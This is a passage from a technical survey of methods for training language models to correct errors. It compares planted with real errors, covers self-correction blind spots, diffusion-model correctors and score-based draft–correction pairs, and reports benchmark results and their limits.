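The training data therefore seemed to contain the right errors and flawless corrections. The models learned to correct planted errors. Qwen recognised all the planted multiplication errors and corrected 99% of them, but it recognised only 78% of its own and corrected 40% of them, about half of those it recognised. Gemma recognised 83% of planted multiplication errors and 20% of its own, and Qwen recognised 94% of planted Sudoku errors and 8% of its own.

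The final answers improved little as a result. Accuracy on multiplication rose by less than 5 percentage points for every model. On Sudoku it rose by about 10 points for Qwen and Llama, and not at all for Gemma. Qwen already solved 92% of the multiplication problems without planted errors, so it had little room to improve, but Llama solved only 2%.

High coverage therefore does not guarantee that a skill learned on the training drafts will transfer to real errors. Wu and colleagues did not measure coverage on Sudoku, so unfamiliar errors might explain some of the drop there, but they can hardly explain the drop on multiplication.

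### Why a familiar error can go uncorrected

Wu and colleagues argue that the planted errors match the real ones overall but not in context. A model makes its mistakes at particular steps of particular problems, while the program plants errors anywhere.

Planted errors may rarely match the mistakes a model would make itself. Suppose a model gets 2% of steps wrong, and at those steps an error-planting program reproduces the model's own mistake 15% of the time. Of 10,000 planted errors, 200 would fall on steps the model gets wrong, and 30 of those would match its own mistake. The other 9,800 would fall on steps the model gets right.

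A model can therefore do very well in training by flagging any step that differs from the one it would have written and replacing it with its own version. This strategy fails on the model's own mistakes, because the wrong step is the one it would have written. That would explain why Qwen sometimes announced a mistake and then repeated it. The explanation for Llama may be simpler, since a model that solves 2% of the problems often cannot do the step correctly.

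The paper is inconsistent about how common the repeats are. It reports that Qwen repeated the original error in 25% of the multiplication cases it failed to correct, but also that models almost always repeat an error they have recognised and not corrected. Out of every 100 real errors, Qwen failed to correct 60, and it had recognised 38 of those. If it repeated the original error in 25% of the 60, or 15 cases, repeats account for at most about 40% of the 38 errors it recognised and failed to correct. Sampling at higher temperatures hardly changed the correction rates.

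A model can also repeat an error merely because it is already in the text. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models hard four-option questions after a conversation in which the assistant had given the same wrong answer ten times. They chose that answer at random, so it was not necessarily one the model was likely to give on its own. When the models answered wrongly, they repeated the planted answer 75% to 99% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong options at random.

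Training with planted wrong answers made three smaller models (2 to 4 billion parameters) more resistant to such answers. On science questions that followed three wrong answers, Gemma 2 2B scored 88% after this training and 71% after the same training without planted errors. But the training did not reliably help the models when they retried problems they had just got wrong themselves. Nam and colleagues point out that ignoring a bad answer only restores what the model could do without it, while a model that has failed on its own may not know how to solve the problem.

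### Whether easier checking helps

Wu and colleagues considered another explanation for the multiplication results. Checking an addition takes about as much work as doing it, so a model that gets a step wrong may be no better at checking it. They chose Sudoku as a second task because checking a move is easier than finding one. Finding a move may require searching the whole board, while checking one requires looking only at the cell and the digits that constrain it.

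Planted errors raised accuracy more on Sudoku for two of the three models, so easier checking may help, but Qwen still recognized only 8% of real errors. Sudoku may also be a weaker test than it appears, because a premature move need not break any rule and the digit may even turn out to be right. To flag such a move, the model has to work out that another digit was still possible, which is harder than spotting two 3s in a row.

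### From self-correction to separate correctors

These were very small models on toy tasks, and a larger model might learn a more general way of checking. The scoring was also strict, and a model got no credit for correcting an error two steps later. In one of the paper's examples, Qwen misses an error at first but corrects it near the end. However, the researchers did not penalise needless corrections, so the experiment provides little evidence about the break rate. They suggest that the results help explain why reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs succeeds, but they did not run reinforcement learning for comparison.

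The most important limit is that the models were correcting their own reasoning as they wrote it. A separate corrector reads a finished draft, often by a different model. If the corrector would have answered correctly where the drafter did not, even the simple rule of flagging surprising steps works. That may be one reason PURR and FAVA improved real drafts after training only on planted errors, though their retrieved evidence probably mattered more. A corrector is more likely to miss errors when it and the drafter come from the same base model, because they are likely to share many mistakes.

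### The same error in two places

Wu and colleagues kept the errors in the model's own reasoning and compared planted ones with real ones. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, instead kept the error the same and changed who appeared to have made it. The error is either in the model's own partly written reply, which the model continues, or in the user's message, which the model answers. Asked for 1 + 1, a model may stop after "The answer is 3" in its own reply, though it explains that the answer is 2 when the user writes the same sentence.

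If a model corrects the user's error but not its own, it cannot be for lack of knowledge. Tsui measures the gap as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

The blind spot is the percentage by which a model's accuracy falls when the error is its own instead of the user's. For example, a model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 28% has a blind spot of 65%. The average for 14 open models not specially trained to reason was 64.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%. The test items range from trivial questions, through school mathematics with errors by GPT-4.1, to competition problems with genuine errors from another model's solutions.

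The blind spot concerns errors that a model can correct in principle, but many of a model's own mistakes are beyond its ability to correct. When Tsui moved errors that models had made themselves into the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Changing the apparent author therefore helps much more with inserted errors than with a model's own.

A separate corrector already receives the draft as part of its input, much like the user's message in this test. A developer who has a model correct its own drafts can get the same benefit by presenting each draft as someone else's text in a new request. The low rates on models' own errors suggest that this alone will not be enough.

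### Correction phrases in training data

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data in which writers rarely correct themselves. He counted words such as "Wait", "But", "However" and "Hmm" in eight public datasets. In five ordinary instruction datasets, the typical example contained none. In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 in one and 170 in the other. This comparison is only suggestive, because he did not adjust the counts for length and reasoning models write very long answers, in which "but" would be common anyway.

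A training experiment gives better evidence. Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning examples that included corrections, and its average blind spot shrank by 76%. On school mathematics, the blind spot was 97% before training, so Llama can have recovered from at most 3% of the errors in its own replies. After training, it recovered from 36%. The result is therefore not explained by the model getting worse at correcting the user, which would also shrink the ratio. More than 98% of the examples were not about mathematics, so the model seems to have learned a general habit of re-examining its work.

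Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89% on average, with no training. It raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 57% to 90%, about the same as DeepSeek-R1, the corresponding reasoning model. But every item in the benchmark contains an error, so prompting the model to reconsider always helps there. Adding the same word after a correct answer might lead the model to change it to a wrong one, and the benchmark does not measure how often this happens.

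This only appears to conflict with the results of Wu and colleagues, whose models also learned a correction phrase. Tsui tested the fine-tuned Llama on errors from other sources, and Wu's models handled those well too. A correction phrase can start a second attempt, but the model still has to produce a different answer, which is the hard part when the error is its own.

### Correctors for diffusion language models

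Most language models write from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills in some of them on each pass, in any order, until none are left. Filling several blanks at once is faster, but the chosen tokens may not fit together. The standard procedure never changes a token once it is placed, so several groups have trained these models to correct themselves.

One way to make training pairs is to replace some tokens in a correct text with wrong ones, either random tokens or the model's own wrong guesses. Using the model's guesses gives real errors with flawless corrections, because when the model fills a blank in a known text, the right token for that position is already available. This does not work when a model writes its answer from left to right, because the answer soon stops lining up word for word with the reference.

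Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error directly in *BackPlay*. They froze LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model, and trained a small add-on detector to estimate whether each token is right. As LLaDA writes, the system blanks out the tokens the detector rates least likely to be right, and LLaDA fills them in again. They trained one detector on random tokens and another on LLaDA's own guesses, keeping everything else the same. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

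| Tokens filled per pass | No correction | Detector trained on random tokens | Detector trained on LLaDA's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.4% | 75.7% | 76.7% |
| 2 | 70.3% | 70.7% | 74.3% |
| 3 | 61.3% | 63.6% | 70.8% |
| 4 | 56.2% | 58.4% | 67.5% |
| 5 | 47.7% | 49.4% | 59.5% |

At four tokens per pass, training on LLaDA's own errors gave a gain of 11.3 points, compared with 2.2 points for random errors. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, random errors still helped at the same speed, with a gain of 5.2 points compared with 9.2 for LLaDA's own errors.

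The detector trained on random tokens added almost no extra passes, which suggests that it seldom scored LLaDA's real mistakes high enough to trigger a correction. Both detectors used the same cut-off, and a lower one might have helped this detector. Extra computation does not explain the whole difference, because the system reached 67.5% with about 50 passes per answer using the better detector, but only 63.6% with about 53 passes using the other.

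A detector trained on random errors can look excellent if the test errors are random too. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) trained a model on a mixture of blanks and random wrong tokens, then replaced 10% of the digits in its test data with random ones. The model's confidence in the correct digits was more than 10,000 times its confidence in the wrong ones, compared with about 8 times for a model trained only on blanks. The results of Liu and colleagues show that this kind of test may be a poor guide to how well a detector finds a model's own errors.

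In *Learn from Your Mistakes*, Schiff, Belhasin and colleagues (2026) trained all of LLaDA instead of an add-on. Their model rewrites tokens directly.

| Training | HumanEval | MBPP | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanks only | 58.5% | 56.9% | 88.9% | 46.6% |
| Blanks and random wrong tokens | 64.0% | 56.9% | 89.0% | 48.5% |
| Blanks and the model's own outputs | 69.5% | 57.4% | 91.4% | 52.0% |
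| The same, with correction passes | 72.6% | 69.3% | 92.2% | 55.1% |

Even before any correction passes, the model trained on its own outputs scored higher than the one trained on random tokens on all four tests, though by only half a point on MBPP. Training on the model's own outputs takes twice as much computation per step. Doubling the training steps for the model in the first row did not close the gap, but Schiff and colleagues report no such check for the model trained on random tokens.

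Diffusion models repeat their mistakes, much as Qwen did. *Revise, Don't Freeze* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked LLaDA to predict tokens again at positions where it had confidently filled in a wrong one. It kept the wrong token 70.1% of the time and found the right one 9.2% of the time. After about 20 minutes of training on its own errors with a single GPU, it kept the wrong token 17.0% of the time and found the right one 50.2% of the time. The experiment had no comparison with random tokens.

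This training helped only when the model could revise tokens it had already written. LLaDA's score on GSM8K rose from 48.0% to 68.3% after training with a procedure that reconsiders every token on every pass. The score fell slightly, from 55.3% to 52.8%, with the standard procedure, which leaves tokens in place.

How a model writes its output can matter more than how it was trained. Drozdova, Nguyen and Fleuret (2026), in *Let It Go or Learn to Self-Correct*, studied a diffusion model that solves Sudoku puzzles, not a language model. Its standard procedure keeps each new grid close to the previous one, and only 31% of its solutions to puzzles with 21 given digits were valid. Training the model on its own imperfect predictions raised this to 87%. Without any new training, the original model reached 95% when it could depart freely from its earlier guesses.

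## Drafts paired with higher-scoring samples

Planted errors often differ from the mistakes a model makes on its own. Developers can avoid this problem by using a drafter's real answers as drafts, and can take the corrections from those answers too. If a model answers the same question ten times, some answers are usually better than others, and a developer can treat any better answer as the correction of any worse one. In *Generating Sequences by Learning to [Self-]Correct*, Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained correctors this way for arithmetic programs, constrained sentences and toxic text. They call the drafter and corrector together a self-corrector, although the two are separate models in their experiments.

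The method needs only questions, a drafter and a value function, which does the job that the parser does in Break-It-Fix-It.

### From a pool of answers to pairs

The algorithm keeps a pool of answers to each training question and works in rounds:

1. Sample several answers to each question from the drafter, score each one with the value function v, and put them all in the pool.
2. Pair each answer y with every answer y′ to the same question that has a higher score. Welleck and colleagues call these value-improving pairs.
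3. Draw batches of pairs, favouring large improvements and similar texts, and train the corrector on them with the ordinary loss, −log p(y′ | x, y).
4. Let the corrector revise answers from the pool, score the results, add them to the pool, and return to step 2.

Step 4 is called exploration. A new answer can become the correction for any worse answer to the same question, or the draft for any better one. The corrector therefore also trains on its own answers as drafts, which is useful because in practice it may revise an answer several times.

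An answer in the pool often has several better ones to choose from. For a draft y, the algorithm picks the correction y′ with probability

P(y′ | y) = exp(α[v(y′) − v(y)] + β·s(y, y′)) / Z(y)

where s measures how similar the two texts are and Z(y) makes the probabilities for each draft add up to 1. Raising α favours corrections with high scores, and raising β favours corrections that resemble the draft.

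For an invented example, suppose the task is to write a sentence containing the words "dog", "park", "bench" and "sit" in any form. The score is the share of the four words that appear, and the pool contains four answers:

- A: "A man sits down." (0.25)
- B: "A dog runs in the park." (0.50)
- C: "A dog sits in the park." (0.75)
- D: "An old man sits on a bench and watches his dog in the park." (1.00)

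The table uses invented similarities and sets both α and β to 4.

| Draft | Correction | Improvement | Similarity | Exponent | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 0.25 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 5% |
| A | C | 0.50 | 0.3 | 3.2 | 19% |
| A | D | 0.75 | 0.4 | 4.6 | 76% |
| B | C | 0.25 | 0.8 | 4.2 | 73% |
| B | D | 0.50 | 0.3 | 3.2 | 27% |
| C | D | 0.25 | 0.4 | 2.6 | 100% |

Draft B usually gets C as its correction, because changing "runs" to "sits" is a small repair. D scores higher but is almost a new sentence. Tripling α to 12 makes D the correction 73% of the time.

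The draft's score doesn't affect these probabilities, because the formula subtracts the same v(y) for every candidate. With right-or-wrong scoring, every improvement equals 1, so α has no effect either and the probabilities depend only on similarity.

Answer D never appears as a draft because no answer scores higher. The method therefore makes no identity pairs, and when answers are scored only as right or wrong, the corrector never trains on a right draft.

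### How good the corrections can be

With no outside editor, the corrections for a training question can be no better than the best answer in its pool, but that answer can be far better than the drafter's average. If a drafter solves a problem 20% of the time, ten samples include at least one right answer 89% of the time. When they do, and the scoring is perfect, every correction for that problem is right. Exploration can raise the limit further by adding answers that the drafter would rarely or never write.

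The improvement comes from the value function, which for arithmetic compares each result with the reference answer. On a new question, the corrector has neither the reference answer nor a pool of samples to choose from. It must generalize from the training pairs, so its answers may not be as good as the corrections it was trained on.

Flawed scoring can lead to flawed corrections, for example when a sample scores well because its answer is right even though its reasoning is unsound. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) writes the chance of a right answer as r + (1 − r)g, where r is the chance of reaching it by reasoning and g is the chance of reaching it some other way, such as guessing, when reasoning fails. Suppose a model reaches the right answer to a four-option question by reasoning on 10% of attempts and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 32.5%, and 69% of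 its right answers are guesses. If each answer includes its reasoning, most of the corrections for that question would contain bad reasoning. The risk is much smaller when the answer is a number or formula that is hard to guess.

Scoring errors matter most on hard questions. Suppose the value function misjudges 5% of answers. At a success rate of 50%, about 5% of the answers it accepts are wrong. At a success rate of 1%, it correctly accepts 0.95% of all answers and mistakenly accepts 4.95%, so 84% of the supposed corrections are wrong. On easy questions, the same errors would teach the corrector to needlessly replace one right answer with another. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) calculates that a grader with a 5% error rate will mark some answers right and others wrong in 34% of groups of eight right answers.

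### Questions that produce no pairs

With right-or-wrong scoring, a question produces a pair only if its pool contains at least one right answer and one wrong one. If each of N independent samples is right with probability p, the chance of this is

1 − p^N − (1 − p)^N

The two subtracted terms are the chances that all the samples are right and that all are wrong.

| Chance that a sample is right | Chance of a pair, 10 samples | Chance of a pair, 100 samples |
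|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| 10% | 65.1% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 65.1% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 9.6% | 63.4% |

Very easy questions drop out as often as very hard ones, but losing them matters less because the drafter seldom gets them wrong. A corrector would be most useful on the hard questions. Even when a hard question produces pairs, they may all depend on a single lucky sample. If one answer in ten is right, all nine wrong drafts get the same correction.

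Reinforcement learning that compares attempts at the same question also loses these questions, as it did with most of the bugs in *SWE-growth*. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that when the success rate p is small, the chance of getting at least one right answer in N samples is roughly N × p, so even a slight rise in p makes a large difference. Exploration can produce such a rise. If the corrector is right 5% of the time and the drafter 1%, ten samples from the corrector have a 40% chance of including at least one right answer.

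However, exploration needs some initial successes. *Self-Taught Self-Correction for Small Language Models* (Moskvoretskii, Biemann and Nikishina, 2025) applied a version of the method to factual questions, using one model as both drafter and corrector. When a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote one draft and one correction per question, none of the corrections improved on its draft in the first round, so there was nothing to train on. Drawing more samples per question solved this. The problem is milder when the score gives partial credit, as in the example with the dog, because a sentence with three of the four words can serve as the correction for a sentence with two.

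Another option is to add the reference answers to the pool, which Welleck and colleagues' algorithm allows. Every question the drafter ever gets wrong then produces a pair, but on the hardest questions the correction is always the reference, which may have little in common with the draft. *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing* (2025) instead prompts a model to revise its failed answers and keeps the revisions that succeed, so the corrections at least respond to the drafts.

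### When the better answer is not a repair

Higher-scoring samples, like reference answers, are not repairs of the draft, so training on them can teach the corrector to write a new answer instead of revising the draft. The similarity term is meant to prevent this.

In one of Welleck and colleagues' examples, the problem is to find how much Mrs. Wilsborough has left from $500 after buying two tickets at $100 each and three at $50 each. The draft program calculates the cost of each set of tickets correctly but then returns the total spent. The corrector changes one line so that the program subtracts both costs from 500. A sample that subtracted the price of each ticket in turn would also be correct, but it would show the draft's mistake much less clearly.

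The similarity term can only choose among the answers in the pool, which may all be far from the draft. Independently written programs can differ a lot: in *Replacing thinking with tool usage enables reasoning in small language models* (2025), wrong programs that Llama 3.1 8B wrote for short Python tasks had an average edit distance of 135.6 from the reference solutions. The average was 39.9 in a second set, where most failures were simple mistakes such as syntax errors and wrong variable names. The nearest correct sample would often be closer to the draft than the reference is, but a draft with the wrong plan may have no working program close to it.

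Newer methods for code repair encourage small edits during training instead of when choosing pairs. *PAFT* (Yang and Jin, 2026) aligns each broken program with its repair and marks the tokens that the corrector should keep. On one set of Java bugs, its corrector repaired 10.1% on the first attempt, compared with 5.9% for a preference-based method. The median size of its edits fell from 61 to 42. *QiMeng-PRepair* (2026) uses reinforcement learning and penalises large edits only once the model repairs programs well enough. In Welleck and colleagues' formula, by contrast, a high β can favour a slightly better neighbour over a fully correct answer, as it did for draft B.

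### Results on arithmetic programs

Welleck and colleagues mainly tested their method on writing short Python programs that solve word problems. The drafter was GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the task, and the corrector started as a copy of the drafter. The value function gave 1 to a program that printed the right answer and 0 to any other. The problems came from MultiArith, a set of simple arithmetic questions, from a mixture of four such sets, and from GSM, a harder set of school mathematics questions.

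The researchers measured accuracy both when the corrector revised every draft once and when it revised only the wrong ones. They compared the two accuracies to get the fix and break rates in the table.

| Problems | Drafts right | Every draft corrected | Only wrong drafts corrected | Fix rate | Break rate | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | 60.00% | 98.33% | 99.17% | 98% | 1% | 99% |
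| Four arithmetic sets | 49.02% | 73.53% | 78.24% | 57% | 10% | 86% |
| GSM | 8.57% | 21.26% | 24.22% | 17% | 35% | 33% |

The gains are large, and on GSM the small model with its corrector did better than a GPT-Neo twice its size, which solved 18.8% of the problems. But the corrector broke about a third of the correct programs on GSM, which did little damage only because so few drafts were correct. One would expect a high break rate from a corrector trained only on wrong drafts. Correcting only the wrong drafts requires knowing which ones are wrong, and the experiment used the reference answers to identify them.

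Most of the benefit came from requiring the correction to score higher than the draft. Without this requirement, accuracy on the four arithmetic sets fell from 78.24% to 62.35%. Drawing pairs uniformly instead of by the formula lowered it only to 77.25%, so the choice among better answers mattered much less. Removing exploration lowered accuracy on all three sets of problems, from 99.17% to 89.20% on MultiArith, from 78.24% to 73.49% on the four arithmetic sets, and from 23.96% to 17.60% on GSM. The main GSM result is slightly higher, at 24.22%. All these figures come from correcting only the wrong drafts.

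The experiment has no model trained on the same correct answers without drafts, so we can't tell how much the drafts helped. Extra training on correct programs alone might have improved the small model, as training on reference answers did on some of LM-Corrector's tasks. The closest comparison is a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo that other researchers trained on extra programs it had sampled itself. Its GSM score rose only from 18.8% to 19.5%.

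The study also dates from 2022, and GPT-Neo was a weak model even then. Current models solve nearly all GSM problems, so a developer would need much harder questions to find enough wrong drafts.

### Correcting GPT-3

Welleck and colleagues then gave the trained arithmetic corrector only incorrect drafts from two versions of GPT-3, a model with about 175 billion parameters. One version, GPT-3 Instruct, was trained to follow instructions.

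| Problems | Drafter | Drafts right | After correction | Fix rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four arithmetic sets | GPT-3 | 46.70% | 80.00% | 62% |
| Four arithmetic sets | GPT-3 Instruct | 84.90% | 90.90% | 40% |
| GSM | GPT-3 | 6.96% | 24.30% | 19% |
| GSM | GPT-3 Instruct | 36.80% | 45.00% | 13% |

A corrector less than a hundredth of the drafter's size repaired some of the drafter's mistakes without training on any of its drafts. It repaired a smaller share of the stronger drafter's mistakes, which fits the idea that stronger models' errors are harder to correct. Training a new corrector on GPT-3 Instruct's drafts raised accuracy slightly, to 92.75% on the four sets and 45.92% on GSM.

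The gains depend on knowing which drafts are wrong. GPT-3 Instruct gets 36.8% of GSM problems right without correction, above the 33% break-even point in the earlier table. If the corrector broke GPT-3's correct programs at the same rate as GPT-Neo's, correcting every draft would add 8.2 points and remove 12.7, a net loss of about 4.5 on GSM, and would lose about two points on the four arithmetic sets. The corrector might break fewer of GPT-3's correct programs, but Welleck and colleagues do not report that test.

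### Constrained sentences and toxic text

In the CommonGen benchmark, a model must write a sentence that contains certain words. GPT-2 wrote the drafts, the value function was the share of required words present, and the corrector could revise each sentence up to three times. Correction raised coverage of the required words from 91.4% to 94.6% and slightly improved a standard measure of sentence quality. Adding a search method that favours the missing words raised coverage to 97.8%, the same as a more elaborate search that took more than eight times as long. On E2E, a set of restaurant descriptions, correction raised coverage from 91.5% to 98.8%, and human ratings of fluency stayed about the same.

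The corrector learned to make the changes that the score rewards. For the required words "walk", "park", "bench", "dog" and "sit", the draft was "A dog sitting on a bench in a park", which lacks "walk". The corrected sentence supplies the word by adding a man walking a dog, but this puts a second dog in the scene. In a restaurant description, a reader would want the missing facts added.

For toxic text, GPT-2 continued 10,000 prompts, 25 times each. The value function was Perspective API, a Google tool that scores the toxicity of a text. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 52.0% to 2.6%, slightly better than the 3.5% of the best reinforcement learning method. Fluency hardly changed, though the continuations became somewhat less varied. The same corrector, applied to every continuation, also worked on larger drafters:

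| Drafter | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 38.3% | 2.7% |
| GPT-3 | 18.2% | 2.5% |
| GPT-3 Instruct | 27.5% | 2.3% |

The results after correction are almost identical for all three drafters. That is good for safety, but it may mean that the corrector replaces much of each draft. In one example, someone called Waters criticises the Trump administration, and the draft continues with insults such as "bunch of idiots". The corrected version has Waters criticise the administration's support for the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement that Trump opposed. The correction removes the insults, but it also replaces the original statement with a misleading one.

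Perspective API supplied both the training scores and the test results, so the test could not detect the API's mistakes. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study the API. They report that it too often marks African-American English and reclaimed slurs as toxic, and that in an early evaluation it gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. A corrector trained on such scores could learn to remove harmless mentions of these groups, and its test score would improve.

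The scores also changed over time. Google retrained the tool without announcing every update, and a later version marked 49% fewer prompts as toxic in RealToxicityPrompts, the collection Welleck and colleagues used. Perspective API's last day of service is December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, after which researchers will be unable to score new correctors in the same way.

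### Adding written feedback

A score shows that one answer is better than another but not why, so Welleck and colleagues also trained correctors that read short feedback with each draft. For CommonGen, the feedback listed the missing words, which raised coverage from 94.6% to 95.9%. For toxic text, it named a type of toxicity to reduce, such as profanity, and the share of prompts with a toxic continuation fell from 2.6% to 2.0%.

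The gain was larger on the four arithmetic sets. When the corrector revised every draft up to five times, accuracy rose from 74.3% without feedback to 81.8% with it. When it revised only wrong drafts, accuracy rose less, from 79.8% to 82.4%. With feedback, revising every draft was therefore almost as accurate as revising only the wrong ones. The likely reason is that the feedback for a right program was the word "Correct", which signaled that the corrector should leave it alone.

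GPT-3 wrote the arithmetic feedback with access to the reference solution, even during the test. The feedback could therefore leak part of the answer, so the researchers treat the result only as a sign that feedback can help. In real use, a feedback model would have to find the errors without that solution.

### Recent systems

Several newer systems use the same kind of pair, often with a single model as both drafter and corrector. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction*, sample several solutions to each mathematics problem and keep only the problems that have both right and wrong solutions. They place a wrong solution before a right one and have the model write a short explanation of the error to go between them. They also include right solutions followed by a message confirming that they are right, which teach the model when to stop, as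 identity pairs would. Giving the two kinds of example about equal weight made the model better at judging its own solutions.

Unlike Welleck and colleagues' results, theirs include a comparison with RAFT, which repeatedly trains a model on its own best answers, without drafts. The table shows accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. SPOC is the full system, which adds reinforcement learning after training on pairs.

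| Starting model | No training | RAFT | Pairs only | SPOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.2% | 55.2% | 53.8% | 61.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.8% | 74.2% | 74.8% | 77.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.6% | 76.6% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | 62.6% | 74.2% | 73.2% | 77.6% |
| Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | 82.8% | 87.4% | 92.6% | 89.6% |

Pairs were clearly better than RAFT only for the last model. For the others, the difference was at most 1.6 points, or eight problems. Even in SPOC, most of the gain came from better first attempts. Llama 3.1 8B improved by 8.8 points in total, 6.8 of them from better first solutions. In its second attempts, it fixed 18 wrong solutions and made 8 right ones wrong, which added the other 2 points.

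Moskvoretskii and colleagues found something similar on factual questions. When Phi-3 Mini wrote new drafts in each round, its best accuracy was 39.2% before correction and 39.4% after. With fixed drafts, as in Welleck and colleagues' method, accuracy was 29.4% before correction and at best 37.4% after. These are the best results from any round on 500 test questions, so they are somewhat optimistic. They suggest that when one model both drafts and corrects, training on corrections can improve its first answers, leaving less to correct.

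Developers can also use separate models for drafting and correcting. In *DICE* (2025), a small model reads a large model's answer, reasons about it and writes its own answer. The training set keeps only reasoning that led to the reference answer. A two-stage procedure finds such reasoning for over 90% of the training questions. *AuPair* (2025) puts pairs of worse and better programs in the prompt as examples, so it needs no training. It worked best when the prompt also included the programs' scores and an instruction.

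*Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (Ding, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses these pairs in reinforcement learning for a model that answers questions about images. The model almost never fixed its own mistakes, even with "Wait" added after its answer, so ordinary training gave it few successes to learn from. The researchers have it write eight responses, each with a first and a second answer, and then recombine them. Any first answer can go with any second, which gives 64 combinations. If half the first answers are wrong and half the second answers are right, 16 of these go from wrong to right. The trained model scored an average of 1.0 point higher across seven tests than the best reinforcement learning method they compared it with.

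Ding and colleagues compared initial fine-tuning on the model's own better samples with fine-tuning on corrections from a larger model that saw both the draft and the reference answer. Reinforcement learning then improved the model more when it had been trained on the larger model's corrections. Training on its own samples had made the model's outputs too uniform, which left reinforcement learning less to explore. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the larger model's ability and how much from writing the correction with the draft in view. It also doesn't show how well a fixed set of pairs prepares a model to correct its own later drafts, which other researchers have tested directly.

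## Fixed pairs tested on the learner's own drafts

A model's drafts change as it trains, so pairs collected beforehand may stop matching them. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind studied this in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, where the same model wrote and corrected the drafts. They used Gemini 1.0 Pro and 1.5 Flash, which are now old, so their diagnosis is more interesting than their scores.

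### Two datasets from the same samples

The researchers had Gemini 1.5 Flash answer problems from MATH and then revise each answer. The instruction warned that there might be an error, without revealing whether there was one. From these samples they built two datasets:

- The first keeps only successful revisions, in which the model itself turned a wrong draft into a right answer. This follows STaR, a method that trains a model on its own successes. The researchers ran three rounds of it.
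- The second pairs wrong answers with right ones. This is Welleck and colleagues' selection by score, but with one model, one round and no exploration.

They also made a larger version of each dataset by adding pairs in which both answers are right. These right-to-right pairs serve the same purpose as identity pairs, although the two answers may differ in wording.

The table shows results on 500 test problems. "Fixed" and "broken" are shares of all the problems, and the last two columns convert them to fix and break rates.

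| Training data | Draft right | Second answer right | Fixed | Broken | Fix rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% | 10% | 30% |
| Successful revisions | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% | 12% | 35% |
| The same, plus right-to-right pairs | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% | 6% | 4% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% | 11% | 7% |
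| The same, plus right-to-right pairs | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The pair-trained model scored 1.8 points higher on its second answers than on its drafts, having corrected 27 wrong answers and spoiled 18 right ones. If fixes and breaks were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 23% of the time. The pair-trained model broke fewer right answers than the untrained model but fixed wrong ones at nearly the same rate.

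Training on successful revisions (wrong-to-right pairs) slightly raised the break rate, perhaps because every draft in that dataset is wrong. Training on right-to-right pairs fixed this problem but halved the fix rate. Combining the two kinds of pairs eliminated both fixes and breaks.

### Collapse to making no change

Kumar and colleagues call one of the two failures behind these results behaviour collapse. They measured the edit distance between each draft and the second answer, relative to the length of both. The untrained model sometimes rewrote a large part of its draft, while the trained models made small edits or none. The paper says this about the models trained on either dataset, but the model trained only on successful revisions changed 25% of its answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right, so the description must fit the model trained with right-to-right pairs better.

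HelpSteer3's corrector also copied its drafts, but a model that corrects itself can reproduce a draft without copying it. Wrong–right pairs can teach the model to solve the problem from scratch. Because the model always wrote its most probable output in these tests, its new solution would often match its draft. The paper does not test this explanation.

Reinforcement learning on the model's own drafts did not prevent the collapse. When the researchers rewarded only the second answer, both answers improved, but the second answer's advantage over the first did not grow, and the model soon stopped changing its drafts. On the training problems, a model can score just as well by getting the draft right and leaving it alone as by repairing a wrong draft. Only learning to repair drafts helps when the model's draft on a new problem is wrong.

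### Drafts that shift away from the training drafts

The other failure is distribution shift. During pair training, the researchers tested the model on drafts it had written before training and on its current drafts. It got better at correcting the old drafts, even slightly better on problems outside the training set, but much worse at correcting its current ones. The trained model's drafts were right about as often as the original's (52.4% and 52.6%), so a shortage of easy errors probably doesn't explain the decline.

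*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) reports a similar gap for two Qwen3 models. They got better at predicting new corrections as they trained on more verified ones, but when they had to continue from an error, they did worse than models that had only the study's standard on-policy training. This was a small pilot, with 20 to 25 test questions per model and little room for improvement.

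### Another model's programs and its own

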